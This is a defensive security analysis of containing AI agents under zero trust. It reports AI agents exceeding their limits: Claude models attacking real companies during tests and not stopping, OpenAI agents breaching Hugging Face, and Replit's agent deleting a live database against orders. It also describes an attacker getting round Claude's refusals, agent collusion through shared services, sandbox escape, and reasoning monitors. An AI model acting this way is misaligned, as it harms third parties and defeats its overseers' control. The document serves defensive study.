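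*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes tests of AgentWorm, an attack on agents that could edit files, run commands and send messages. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The most specific written warning reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. Temporary sandboxes that kept agents from changing their permanent configuration stopped the full chain of infection in every case tested.

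Finding the first compromised agent may not be enough to stop an attack. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a simulated system that still collapsed after defenders had detected and repaired the original attackers, because agents those attackers had infected kept spreading the harm. Revoking one agent's credentials would likewise leave any agents it had infected able to spread harm.

There is less evidence from realistic settings. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, persistent memory and a shared chat server. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports eleven representative cases from that study, including some in which unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Because the researchers could try whatever they liked, the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

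### Isolating shared services

The most direct remedy is to stop agents from sharing services. If 1,000 agents use one service, it connects 499,500 pairs of agents. If every group of 10 has its own copy, the 100 copies connect only 4,500 pairs in total. Giving each agent its own copy connects no pairs, but agents that work on the same program have to read each other's code.

Where agents need to share, the system can limit who reads what they write. *AgentKernel* (2026) keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly authorizes sharing. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that writing information to a shared place must never silently widen its audience. In the finance example, only those allowed to read the confidential file could then read a wiki page based on it. This would eliminate all 600 forbidden flows, and both agents could still use the wiki for other things.

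In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July intrusion, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. This is a fair warning about sandboxes that may contain undiscovered flaws. It applies less to a shared service that the organization has removed, since even a more capable agent can't leave messages on a server that no longer exists.

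Giving every agent its own identity makes messages easier to trace, but it doesn't close the channel. The finance and sales agents already had separate identities, and the 600 flows existed anyway.

### Authorization that follows delegation

Another approach is to change what an agent may do when something happens to a related agent. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) applies this to chains of delegation. Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to B, which passes part of that to C. If A is later compromised, C still has a valid identity and valid permissions, so an ordinary check would approve its requests.

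Agent-ZTA keeps the authority that C received separate from the authority it may use at the moment. Let D be the set of actions that the chain delegated to C. Let M be the set that the current security mode of this branch of work allows, and K the set that policy allows given the reported condition of C and the relevant agents above it. Then C may do only what is in all three:

E = D ∩ M ∩ K

A security report can therefore take permissions away from C or restore them, but it can never give C more than the chain delegated.

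When C makes a request, the policy engine verifies the delegation chain and checks that the action is in D. It then works out which agents above C matter for this action, looks up their latest reported condition, and applies the restrictions. An event at C can also restrict what B and A may do on the same branch, while their other work continues.

Khan and Syed work through several cases in which C's delegation covers reading and writing, and A's condition matters only for writing:

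| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| All agents are in normal condition | C may read and write |
| A monitor reports a problem with A | C may read but not write |
| The required report on A is missing or out of date | C may not write |
| C takes in untrusted material | C may not write on this branch, and other branches are unaffected |
| An agent outside the chain has a problem | Nothing changes |

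These decisions follow from the rules and, as Khan and Syed state, are not measurements. Khan and Syed report no tests of the system, so its effect on attacks and on legitimate work is unknown. The system also relies on a separate monitor to detect the problem, and two agents that use only their ordinary permissions might never trigger it.

The last row of the table shows Agent-ZTA's main limitation against collusion. It acts on declared relations, which are those in its record of who delegated what to whom. In the wiki example, different managers assigned the finance agent and the sales agent, so no record connects them. If a monitor reported that the finance agent had been compromised, Agent-ZTA could restrict it, but the sales agent would keep all its permissions and could still email whatever it had read on the wiki.

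Developers could extend the system to treat every shared service as a relation. But if 1,000 agents used the same wiki, an alert about one could then restrict the other 999. To avoid that, the system would have to record which agent had read which page.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a related system that records the actions of every agent in a delegation chain and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system cut the success rate for stealing data from 75–100% to zero. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points with human approval available and 13.9 without. The tests inserted the attacker's action at a fixed point, so they did not measure how well the system stops an attacker who adapts. In a separate set of attacks designed by Muruaga, the system blocked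 23 of 24 forbidden variants. The other succeeded because it was split across two sessions and the system keeps no history between them. Agents that work for different people would normally be in different sessions too.

Wu and Gong's system tracks the information itself and needs no record of delegation. Software beside each agent attaches a label to outgoing messages, and the label stays with the information even when another agent summarizes it. Before the marketing agent sends its email, its software checks with the research department's software whether the email is allowed and receives only a yes or no.

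The system scored 0.95 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught, and a filter based on written instructions scored 0.85. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.89, because 160 of the 200 test scenarios were violations, so both scores are less impressive than they look. The labels mattered, since the system's score fell to 0.53 without them. The system can enforce only rules that some department has recorded, and it requires every agent's messages to pass through its software.

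### Outcomes that no member could reach alone

The most telling observation would be a group of agents repeatedly reaching a forbidden outcome that no member can reach alone, with each member using only the services it was allowed to use. Tan and colleagues come close to observing this. A copy without an answer had only a 2.5% chance of guessing a random value closely enough, and every copy had permission to edit the wiki. But the rule against sharing was only in the prompt, and no policy engine was set up to enforce it. The experiment shows that permission to use a shared service can be enough for forbidden cooperation, but not that a system designed to prevent such cooperation would fail.

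A better test would give the same forbidden goal to a group with a shared service, to the same group without it, and to a single agent. The single agent should get the group's total budget (100 million tokens if 100 agents get 1 million each), because otherwise the group might succeed simply by doing more work. Investigators would also have to confirm that the policy allowed every request, as they would for a single agent's chain of calls.

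Suppose the group with the service succeeds in 40 of 100 trials, the group without it in 4, and the single agent in 3. The service then accounts for most of the successes, and the organization can close it or control what passes through it. If the single agent also succeeds in about 40 trials, the problem is the budget or the individual permissions. If the group without the service also succeeds in about 40, its members either don't need to communicate or have found another channel, and the organization will have to search for the kind of overlooked connection Lampson warned about.

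## What do other incident reports show?

Missing or broken controls explain most published incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026. None of the eight cases below clearly shows an agent causing harm while every zero trust control worked as specified. This is limited support for the zero trust design, because few reports describe the victim's controls in detail and organizations rarely publish compromises they manage to contain.

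What an incident shows depends on the agent's role in it. An agent that attacks from outside tests how well a network limits an intruder. A hijacked agent has its own identity and permissions, so it also tests whether the system can verify requests. An assistant that oversteps while working for its legitimate user mostly tests the permissions somebody chose for it.

### Agents used as attackers

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organizations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the major steps, while agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

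Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Inside the victims' networks, Claude collected credentials, worked out which services each one gave access to, and used them to move further into the networks. In one database theft, it also created a new account as a way back in. These steps cast doubt on the assumption of a bounded blast radius but don't refute it, because Anthropic could see only what Claude did and doesn't describe the victims' controls.

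The failed intrusions are equally hard to interpret. Some targets may have had excellent controls, but Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that didn't work. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no technical indicators, traces other defenders can search for in their own systems.

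A breach of nine Mexican government agencies is much better documented. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one unidentified person broke into them with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials. A summary of its findings, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, lists 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands, or about five commands per prompt. The attacker accessed about 195 million taxpayer records. Claude sometimes refused to help or asked for proof of authorization, but the attacker reworded the request or switched to a GPT model.

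Gambit blames poor patching, weak management of credentials, and inadequate segmentation (dividing a network into parts that an intruder can't easily move between). It says AI made these ordinary weaknesses much easier to exploit. This supports the view that organizations have neglected the fundamentals, but it also means that one person can now exploit these weaknesses on a scale that used to require a team. Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that the company had announced $61 million in funding a week earlier. The recovered logs are still better evidence than a company's description of an attack.

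In the same campaign, the attacker compromised the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey but apparently never reached its industrial systems. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude found a server connecting the two and judged it a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then tried many passwords on the server's login page, but all failed. Dragos found no further evidence of a breach on the industrial side.

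This is a rare published case of a boundary stopping an agent, but it supports zero trust only weakly. A single password protected the page, so a stolen password might have been enough. Prevention worked in this case, though Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, may well be right in concluding that prevention alone will become less effective.

### Agents and tools that attackers hijacked

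The Drift theft of August 2025 is a borderline case because the attacker stole the sales chatbot's tokens and didn't need the chatbot. According to *Assume Breach for AI Agents*, an online security guide, the stolen data included keys and tokens for cloud services from Amazon and Snowflake. A token for sales records could therefore give access to systems unrelated to sales. Even without Koning's proposed location rule, the victims could have limited the further damage by keeping cloud credentials out of their sales records.

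A smaller theft at METR, which evaluates AI models, is more informative because METR published what it had meant to protect. METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. A fault silently switched off the server's login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its key to an AI developer's models, and got it. The attacker also set up lasting access to the server.

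Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in model credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice sooner because its normal work uses huge amounts of computing and often produces strange errors. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on the key at the time. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a growing number of similar thefts.

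METR's principles overlap heavily with zero trust: central identity management with strong authentication, network isolation, minimal permissions, and monitoring. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity. The researcher had no access to the two most sensitive levels, and METR believes the attacker didn't reach them either. These controls therefore limited the blast radius for sensitive data as planned, but not for spending, because METR had set no spending limit.

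The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026) presents the theft as a failure of visibility. Poor visibility explains why the theft lasted three weeks, but not how it started. A complete inventory of agents would have helped METR find the server, but it wouldn't have fixed the login.

In May, attackers used agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public services. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its data. A bug in the tool could have given outsiders access to unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had put sensitive material in it by mistake. The attackers tried the tool in passing but apparently didn't find the bug, which an independent researcher later reported. METR had taken the tool offline and restored it without noticing the bug. Sensitive data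 stayed safe in both incidents, but in May this was partly luck, because limits based on sensitivity don't protect sensitive data stored in the wrong place.

The largest theft shows that an attacker can benefit from a compromise even after the victim revokes access. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the cryptocurrency exchange's own incident report. In June 2026 an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with, and they still had that information after the reset.

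In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After several rounds of interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. On October 29 they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorizes transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

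The AI tool's part in this is hard to classify without knowing its permissions. If Binance had deliberately let the tool run commands on colleagues' machines, and employees needed this for their work, the controls may have been insufficient. If nobody needed the tool to have that power, least privilege was missing. If the attackers exploited a bug, the control was faulty. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done the rest without AI.

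Binance could also have limited the damage after the attack began. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. No person could have reacted in time to save the first wallets, but an automatic cap on total withdrawals would probably have saved much of the rest. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials.

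### Agents that overstepped

Agents can also cause damage when nobody is attacking. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent's permissions allowed the deletion, and Lemkin's instruction was the only safeguard. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. An agent building an application rarely needs to delete live data, so this was a missing control, not a failure of least privilege.

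In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the incidents involved six of these runs. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the testing company that ran the environment, had left them connected.

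In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the company was real but didn't stop. In another run, an internal research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets, then stopped when it realized the target was real.

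The remaining run is the clearest example of how a blast radius can grow. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. Claude's code stole credentials from the company, and Claude then used them to reach more of the company's systems. A machine that regularly runs unknown code should be able to reach as little as possible, so this looks more like a poor deployment than a limit of zero trust.

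The models mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords and using services that required no login. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed within a month. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two problems in the models themselves, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now uses an automatic monitor that can block an agent's escape attempt before it runs.

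### Sorting the incidents

The table applies the sorting test to these cases and to the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Incident | Agent's role | Controls that failed | Type | Assumption strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Assistant that overstepped | No separation of development and live data | Absent | Fixed permissions |
| Drift theft, August 2025 | Hijacked tool, through its tokens | No rule about where tokens could be used | Absent | Verified requests, bounded blast radius |
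| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Attacker | Not published | Unknown | Bounded blast radius |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Attacker | Patching, credentials, segmentation | Absent and faulty | Bounded blast radius |
| METR key theft, March 2026 | Hijacked tool | Login check, spending limit | Faulty, absent | Bounded blast radius, for spending only |
| Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | Test agent that overstepped | Isolation of the tests, victims' logins | Faulty, absent | Bounded blast radius |
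| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test agent that overstepped | Shared credential, software flaws, message board | Mostly absent or faulty, with the board arguably insufficient | Bounded blast radius, fixed permissions |
| Binance, June to October 2026 | Hijacked tool | Limits on the AI tool, use of stolen credentials | Depends on the tool's permissions | Verified requests, bounded blast radius |

At least six of the eight cases involve a missing or broken control, so they are weak evidence about the design of perimeterless security. But they show that many organizations give agents access before basic controls are in place.

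When one control breaks, investigators can also miss another that was insufficient, because they tend to stop once they have found a cause. At METR the login check failed, but the agent could also read its own key and gave it to a stranger who asked. Even if the login check had worked, an authorized visitor with bad intentions or a document with planted instructions might have got the key the same way. To find out, investigators would have to fix the login check and repeat the attack.

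The table also overrepresents incidents that bear on the assumption of a bounded blast radius, because people notice stolen data and emptied wallets and eventually investigate. An agent that combines permitted actions to produce a forbidden result may set off no alarm, so its owner might never learn that there was anything to report.

### What surveys of agent incidents measure

Surveys cover many organizations at once. *Assume Breach for AI Agents* cites a 2026 Gravitee survey of 919 respondents, in which 88% of organizations reported confirmed or suspected security incidents involving agents in the past year. Gravitee sells software for managing and securing the connections that agents use, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

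The sample is large enough. If Gravitee had chosen the respondents at random, the margin of error would be only about 2 percentage points. The bigger uncertainties are who answered and what they counted. Suppose organizations with an incident were three times as likely to take part as those without one. A true rate of 71% would then produce the reported 88%, because

(3 × 0.71) / (3 × 0.71 + 0.29) ≈ 0.88.

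The phrase "confirmed or suspected" also groups a proven theft with an administrator's worry about a strange log entry. An organization with one incident among 10,000 agents gives the same answer as one whose only agent leaked its customer list. The question can't show whether controls were absent, faulty or insufficient.

According to *Assume Breach for AI Agents*, only 14.4% of agents in the same survey went into use with full approval from security and IT staff. If most agents skipped that review, we should expect many incidents under any architecture. A survey could provide evidence about zero trust only if it compared incident rates among organizations with similar agents but different controls.

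The guide also shows why secondhand incident stories need checking. It describes a $3.2 million fraud through a purchasing agent at an unnamed manufacturer in the second quarter of 2026. The description is in the past tense, but elsewhere the guide refers to mid-2026 as in the future. Without a company name or a source, the story shouldn't count as evidence.

Similar problems affect two figures that The Hacker News takes from Veeam, which sells backup and data protection software. In Veeam's research, 70% of organizations said that AI workflows already touched sensitive data without full oversight, and 67% said that IT staff couldn't fully track the workflows employees were building. The article applies these figures to organizations in general, but the press release it links to is about Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The article also promotes a SANS security checklist through a link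 with "Sponsored_Content" in its address. The figures may be accurate, but they measure oversight rather than harm.

Companies that investigate breaches have better information about each case. *Assume Breach for AI Agents* cites a Unit 42 report covering more than 750 engagements, in which weaknesses in identity management played a part in nearly 90% of investigations. But these are all organizations that called for help. If the same weaknesses were as common in comparable organizations that had no breach, the figure would not be evidence that they cause breaches.

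### The missing denominator

To judge how well zero trust contains agents, we need to know how many compromises stayed within the planned blast radius as well as how many escaped it. Companies have little reason to publish the contained cases. Suppose 1,000 agents are compromised in one year and the controls contain 950 of them. If companies publish 2% of the contained cases and 60% of the escapes, the public sees 19 contained cases and 30 escapes. Escapes then make up about 61% of published compromises, although they are only 5% of all compromises.

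Suppose instead that 345 of the 1,000 escape, and companies publish 20% of the contained cases. The public then sees 131 contained cases and 207 escapes, so escapes again make up about 61% of published cases. The true escape rate is nearly seven times as high as in the first example, but nobody could tell this from the published share.

Incident reports also omit undetected compromises, which makes zero trust look better than it is. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers used its models, and Gambit learned of the Mexican breach from materials the attacker had left behind. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no logs with an AI company. If the victim also notices nothing, nobody reports the attack.

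Few reports give the total number of runs, and the rates from those that do are hard to compare. Anthropic counted successful intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate in AISI's July accident was about 1,900 times as high, at 10 of 122 runs, but AISI included failed attempts and had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's rate also depends on how many of its runs actually had an open path to the internet. If only 600 did, the rate among those was 1 in 100.

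Binance says it stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea this year, and one theft succeeded. These numbers may make its defenses look better than they were, because it is hard to decide what counts as a success. After the June infection, Binance removed the attackers from the engineer's computer and could reasonably have counted that as a threat it stopped, but the attackers still used what they had learned there to choose their next victim.

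Public databases don't supply the missing information. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary gives the target, the models and the dates, and says that the attackers compromised the office systems and attempted to reach the industrial ones. It doesn't mention the controls on either set of systems. That is enough to count incidents, but not to learn why the attackers got into one part of the network and apparently not the other.

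The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures by AI laboratories in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, although they do show that the risk is real. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted the review that led to Anthropic's, so a sudden increase in reports may mean only that more companies have started to look.

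### What a useful incident report must contain

An outside reader would need the following facts to decide whether an incident counts against the design of zero trust:

1. **The agent and its role.** The report names the model, its tools, its budget and any safeguards that were switched off. It also says whether the agent was attacking, hijacked or overstepping.
2. **The limits set beforehand.** A dated document lists what the agent's task required and which resources it was meant to reach. METR's four levels of sensitivity are a good start, though they cover data and credentials and not spending.
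3. **The controls on the agent's path.** For each one, investigators state whether it was in force, how they know, and whether it worked as specified. Controls that stopped something belong here too.
4. **The decisive requests.** The report gives the policy engine's decision on each and the information it had at the time. For Binance, this would include every request the attackers made through the AI tool.
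5. **The full reach.** Investigators list every resource the agent opened, every credential it copied or created, and the attempts that failed.
6. **The times.** These include the first access, the first alert, the first human response, each revocation, and the last time any stolen or newly created credential worked.
7. **What remained.** The agent may have left behind altered memory, new accounts or copied keys. The attackers may also have kept useful knowledge about employees and systems.
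8. **The denominator.** The organization says how many similar agents it ran in the same period, how many compromises it found, and how many of those it contained.
9. **The investigators and their limits.** The report says who paid them, which logs were missing, and who could remove or change passages before publication.
10. **A repeat of the attack.** Testers run the same kind of agent with the same budget after the repairs, and report whether it fails.

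The second, third and fourth items matter most for classifying a failure, because without them a reader can't tell whether a control worked but was insufficient, or was missing or broken. None of the eight incidents has a public record of all three for every step that mattered.

METR comes fairly close on several of the others. It states what it meant to protect, why it missed the theft, and what it changed. It also discloses that it showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. It could publish this much partly because the damage was small. A company that has lost customer data has to consider lawsuits, and a precise list of its controls could help the next attacker.

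Companies could avoid much of that risk by giving the details to an outside investigator who publishes only the classification and the evidence for it. Reports on contained compromises would be even easier to publish, since the company would have little to be ashamed of. A useful report could be as short as "An agent followed a planted instruction, tried to open eleven resources outside its limits, failed each time, and lost all access four minutes after the first alert."

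## How do organizations revise an entrenched security architecture?

Organizations usually take years to replace a security architecture, even after most specialists agree that it is out of date. Zero trust took sixteen years to go from an industry campaign to a US government standard. AI agents improve too quickly for that, so an organization that relies on zero trust should decide in advance what evidence would make it change the design. Most revisions proposed in 2026 keep zero trust's identity and permission checks but make them stricter. OpenAI has also reintroduced a boundary, to contain its agents rather than to keep intruders out.

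### From the Jericho Forum to federal policy

In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue that companies could no longer rely on a security perimeter around their networks, because business partners, laptops and web traffic already crossed it every day. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critique of Anthropic's guidance on agents, traces the idea from the forum to John Kindervag's first paper on zero trust in 2010. The forum described the problem well, but it could not make anyone rebuild a network that still worked.

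Google had a stronger reason to act, because intruders linked to China broke into its corporate network in 2009. Google disclosed the attack in January 2010. It then designed BeyondCorp, which lets employees reach internal applications from any network through a proxy that checks each request. Google first described the system publicly in December 2014, when the migration was still under way.

Google migrated cautiously. It put a simulator on employees' computers that recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked, so it could see whose work the change would interrupt before moving them. Once well over 99.9% of a person's traffic had been compatible for 30 days in a row, the simulator could start blocking the rest. After another 30 successful days, the computer was ready to move to the new network.

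The US government acted after a different intrusion. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had tampered with an update to SolarWinds' network management software and used it to enter several federal agencies. In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 gave agencies 60 days to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how agencies spend and operate, issued memorandum M-22-09, which set specific goals for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that even OMB considered these goals a starting point. The Department of Defense required 91 zero trust activities by 2027 and set more demanding goals for 2032.

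The SolarWinds breach pushed the government to adopt zero trust. It didn't show that zero trust would have stopped the attack, since the malicious code arrived in an update from a trusted supplier. But NIST had published its zero trust standard four months before the breach was discovered, so the government had a replacement ready. If nobody has a tested design for agents when the next large breach happens, organizations will probably adopt whatever vendors are selling.

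Adoption is now wide but incomplete. In a survey of 303 security leaders that Gartner published in 2024, 63% said their organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy, but in most cases it covered half of their systems or less. The US military is still working through its list. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) describes new guidelines from the National Security Agency (NSA) that divide the 91 activities into three phases. Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026) reports that the second and third phases contain 36 and 41 activities, which leaves 14 for the first. The guidelines appeared in January 2026, about 20 months before the military's deadline. NSA has not committed to guidelines for the advanced level, and its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) says only that it may develop further phases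 later.

### Password expiry, a rule that changed without a breach

Security rules can also change because somebody tests them. For decades, organizations made employees change their passwords every few months so that a thief who had stolen one would lose access at the next change. Even if this worked perfectly, a password stolen at a random moment under a 90-day rule would stay useful for 45 days on average.

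Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested the idea in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). They wrote a program that guessed each new password from the previous one and ran it on the password histories of more than 7,700 old university accounts. For 17% of the accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses. An attacker who had both the old password and the scrambled password file could find 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each. People had mostly made small, predictable changes, such as increasing a number by one.

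NIST advised against routine password expiry in 2017 and prohibited it in its 2025 revision, though users must still change a password when there is evidence that someone has stolen it. The study's conclusion thus became NIST's advice after seven years and a requirement after fifteen. M-22-09 also told federal agencies to drop routine expiry.

The study was persuasive because it measured whether the rule achieved its stated purpose. Few comparable measurements exist for zero trust.

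### What slows a revision

Old systems are the most obvious obstacle. Resilient Cyber describes networks that weren't designed to be divided into small segments and older software that can't use modern identity systems. Its example is a large company with 200 business units, several identity providers, and a decade of mergers that it never fully integrated. Replacing one login system there may require changes to hundreds of applications, some of which no longer have an owner. The company has to keep operating during the change, so it runs the old and new designs side by side, and an intruder can attack the weaker one.

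Contracts and compliance rules can keep a design in use after evidence shows it should change. Where a password is the only proof of identity, the payment card standard, PCI DSS, still requires companies either to change it every 90 days or to analyze each account's security continuously. Companies that take cards accept the standard by contract, so a small merchant without the means for continuous analysis can't drop scheduled password changes, as NIST advises, unless it adds a second proof of identity. That would be safer anyway, but it costs money and may require a new supplier. Agents create a similar problem when auditors require an annual review of permissions. A company can pass that review even if its agents' permissions are far too broad for most of the year.

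Responsibility is usually divided as well. One team buys the agent, another manages identities, a third runs the network, and an outside developer can change the model. Each may reasonably think the combined risk is someone else's job. Resilient Cyber also cites internal politics and slow approval of changes as obstacles.

Finally, stricter controls interrupt legitimate work. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann examined this problem in *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (2019), using records from more than 3,000 US hospitals. In the three years after a data breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and the 30-day death rate after heart attacks rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. Stricter logins are a plausible explanation, but the study didn't observe what each hospital had changed. The findings are still a good reason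 to measure delays and blocked work before and after a repair.

People also avoid controls that slow them down. Clinton (2026) writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when companies refuse requests for agents, employees use them without permission, and the security team can't monitor the agents or switch them off. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and so has an interest in companies approving these requests, but refusing earlier technologies had the same effect.

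### Breaches, near misses and narrow repairs

A breach doesn't reliably overcome these obstacles. Ahmad, Hadgkiss and Ruighaver studied a large global bank for *Incident Response Teams* (2012). The bank followed detailed best practice, but its responders concentrated on technical repairs and keeping the business running. They rarely passed what they learned to the people who wrote policy or assessed risks. The bank formally reviewed high-impact incidents, but paid less attention to incidents that did little damage and could have taught it a lot.

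Near misses can even make people more confident. In experiments for *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission, who made the same decisions in every version. When the mission escaped disaster only by luck, participants treated the outcome as evidence of good judgment, rating the manager almost as highly as after a clean success and much more highly than after a failure.

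Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to the early warnings, and that response fits both findings. OpenAI let the test continue in June and repaired one server in July. These decisions solved the immediate problems, but neither led OpenAI to ask whether agents should share a server.

These studies cover one bank and a set of laboratory experiments, so they don't show how often organizations make such mistakes. But they suggest that an organization shouldn't wait until after an incident to decide whether to revise its design, because by then the people involved want to restore service and have reasons to consider the outcome acceptable.

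### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI changed much more after July 20, when it learned that its agents had attacked another company. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI blocked the hacking test entirely that day and at first denied all outbound network access to the research workloads involved. By July 23 it had reported shutting down every workload that used the main model's family, though it found one more version on July 29. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and its largest planned such run was still on hold in late August.

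The new design assumes that an agent will sometimes break out of its sandbox. High-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine instead of the containers OpenAI used before. The Stack explains that containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the whole machine. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, and hardware helps separate it from the host, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel still needs another to get out.

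The sandbox and the surrounding cluster of computers also restrict the network separately. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through any service except one that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. These changes address the route the agents took through the package server in July.

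An agent that keeps the access it has gained can beat independent controls one at a time, so OpenAI is too optimistic when it argues that the agent must beat several "simultaneously". OpenAI also wants its own models to attack its research systems continuously, because an ordinary configuration change can reopen a path that was closed the week before. In August, it described this continuous testing as work in progress.

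The change in who may stop a test is just as important. Monitoring software now checks models' reasoning and actions, and severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test.

A simple calculation supports that reversal. If a pause costs *C* and an escape would cost *L*, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a real escape is greater than *C*/*L*. With illustrative costs of $50,000 for a pause and $5 million for an escape, pausing saves money on average whenever that probability is above 1%, even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

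OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitors better at recognizing this behavior, so they may do worse on new kinds of behavior. OpenAI's plan includes both finished changes and tools it was still developing, such as one to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

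### Anthropic's framework and the test of tedium

Anthropic's framework, published in May 2026, changes zero trust without replacing it. Its three levels let organizations start small. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) lists Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. The table uses the names and controls in Pomerium's guide.

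| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates, with both sides of a connection proving who they are | Identity tied to security hardware |
| Permissions | Fixed roles, with everything else denied | Rules that consider context, with extra rights only during a task | A new decision at every action, with access that ends when the work does |
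| Isolation | Services accept only callers they can identify | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data even during processing |
| Response | Alerts at set thresholds | Automatic containment | Automated plans that coordinate several security tools |

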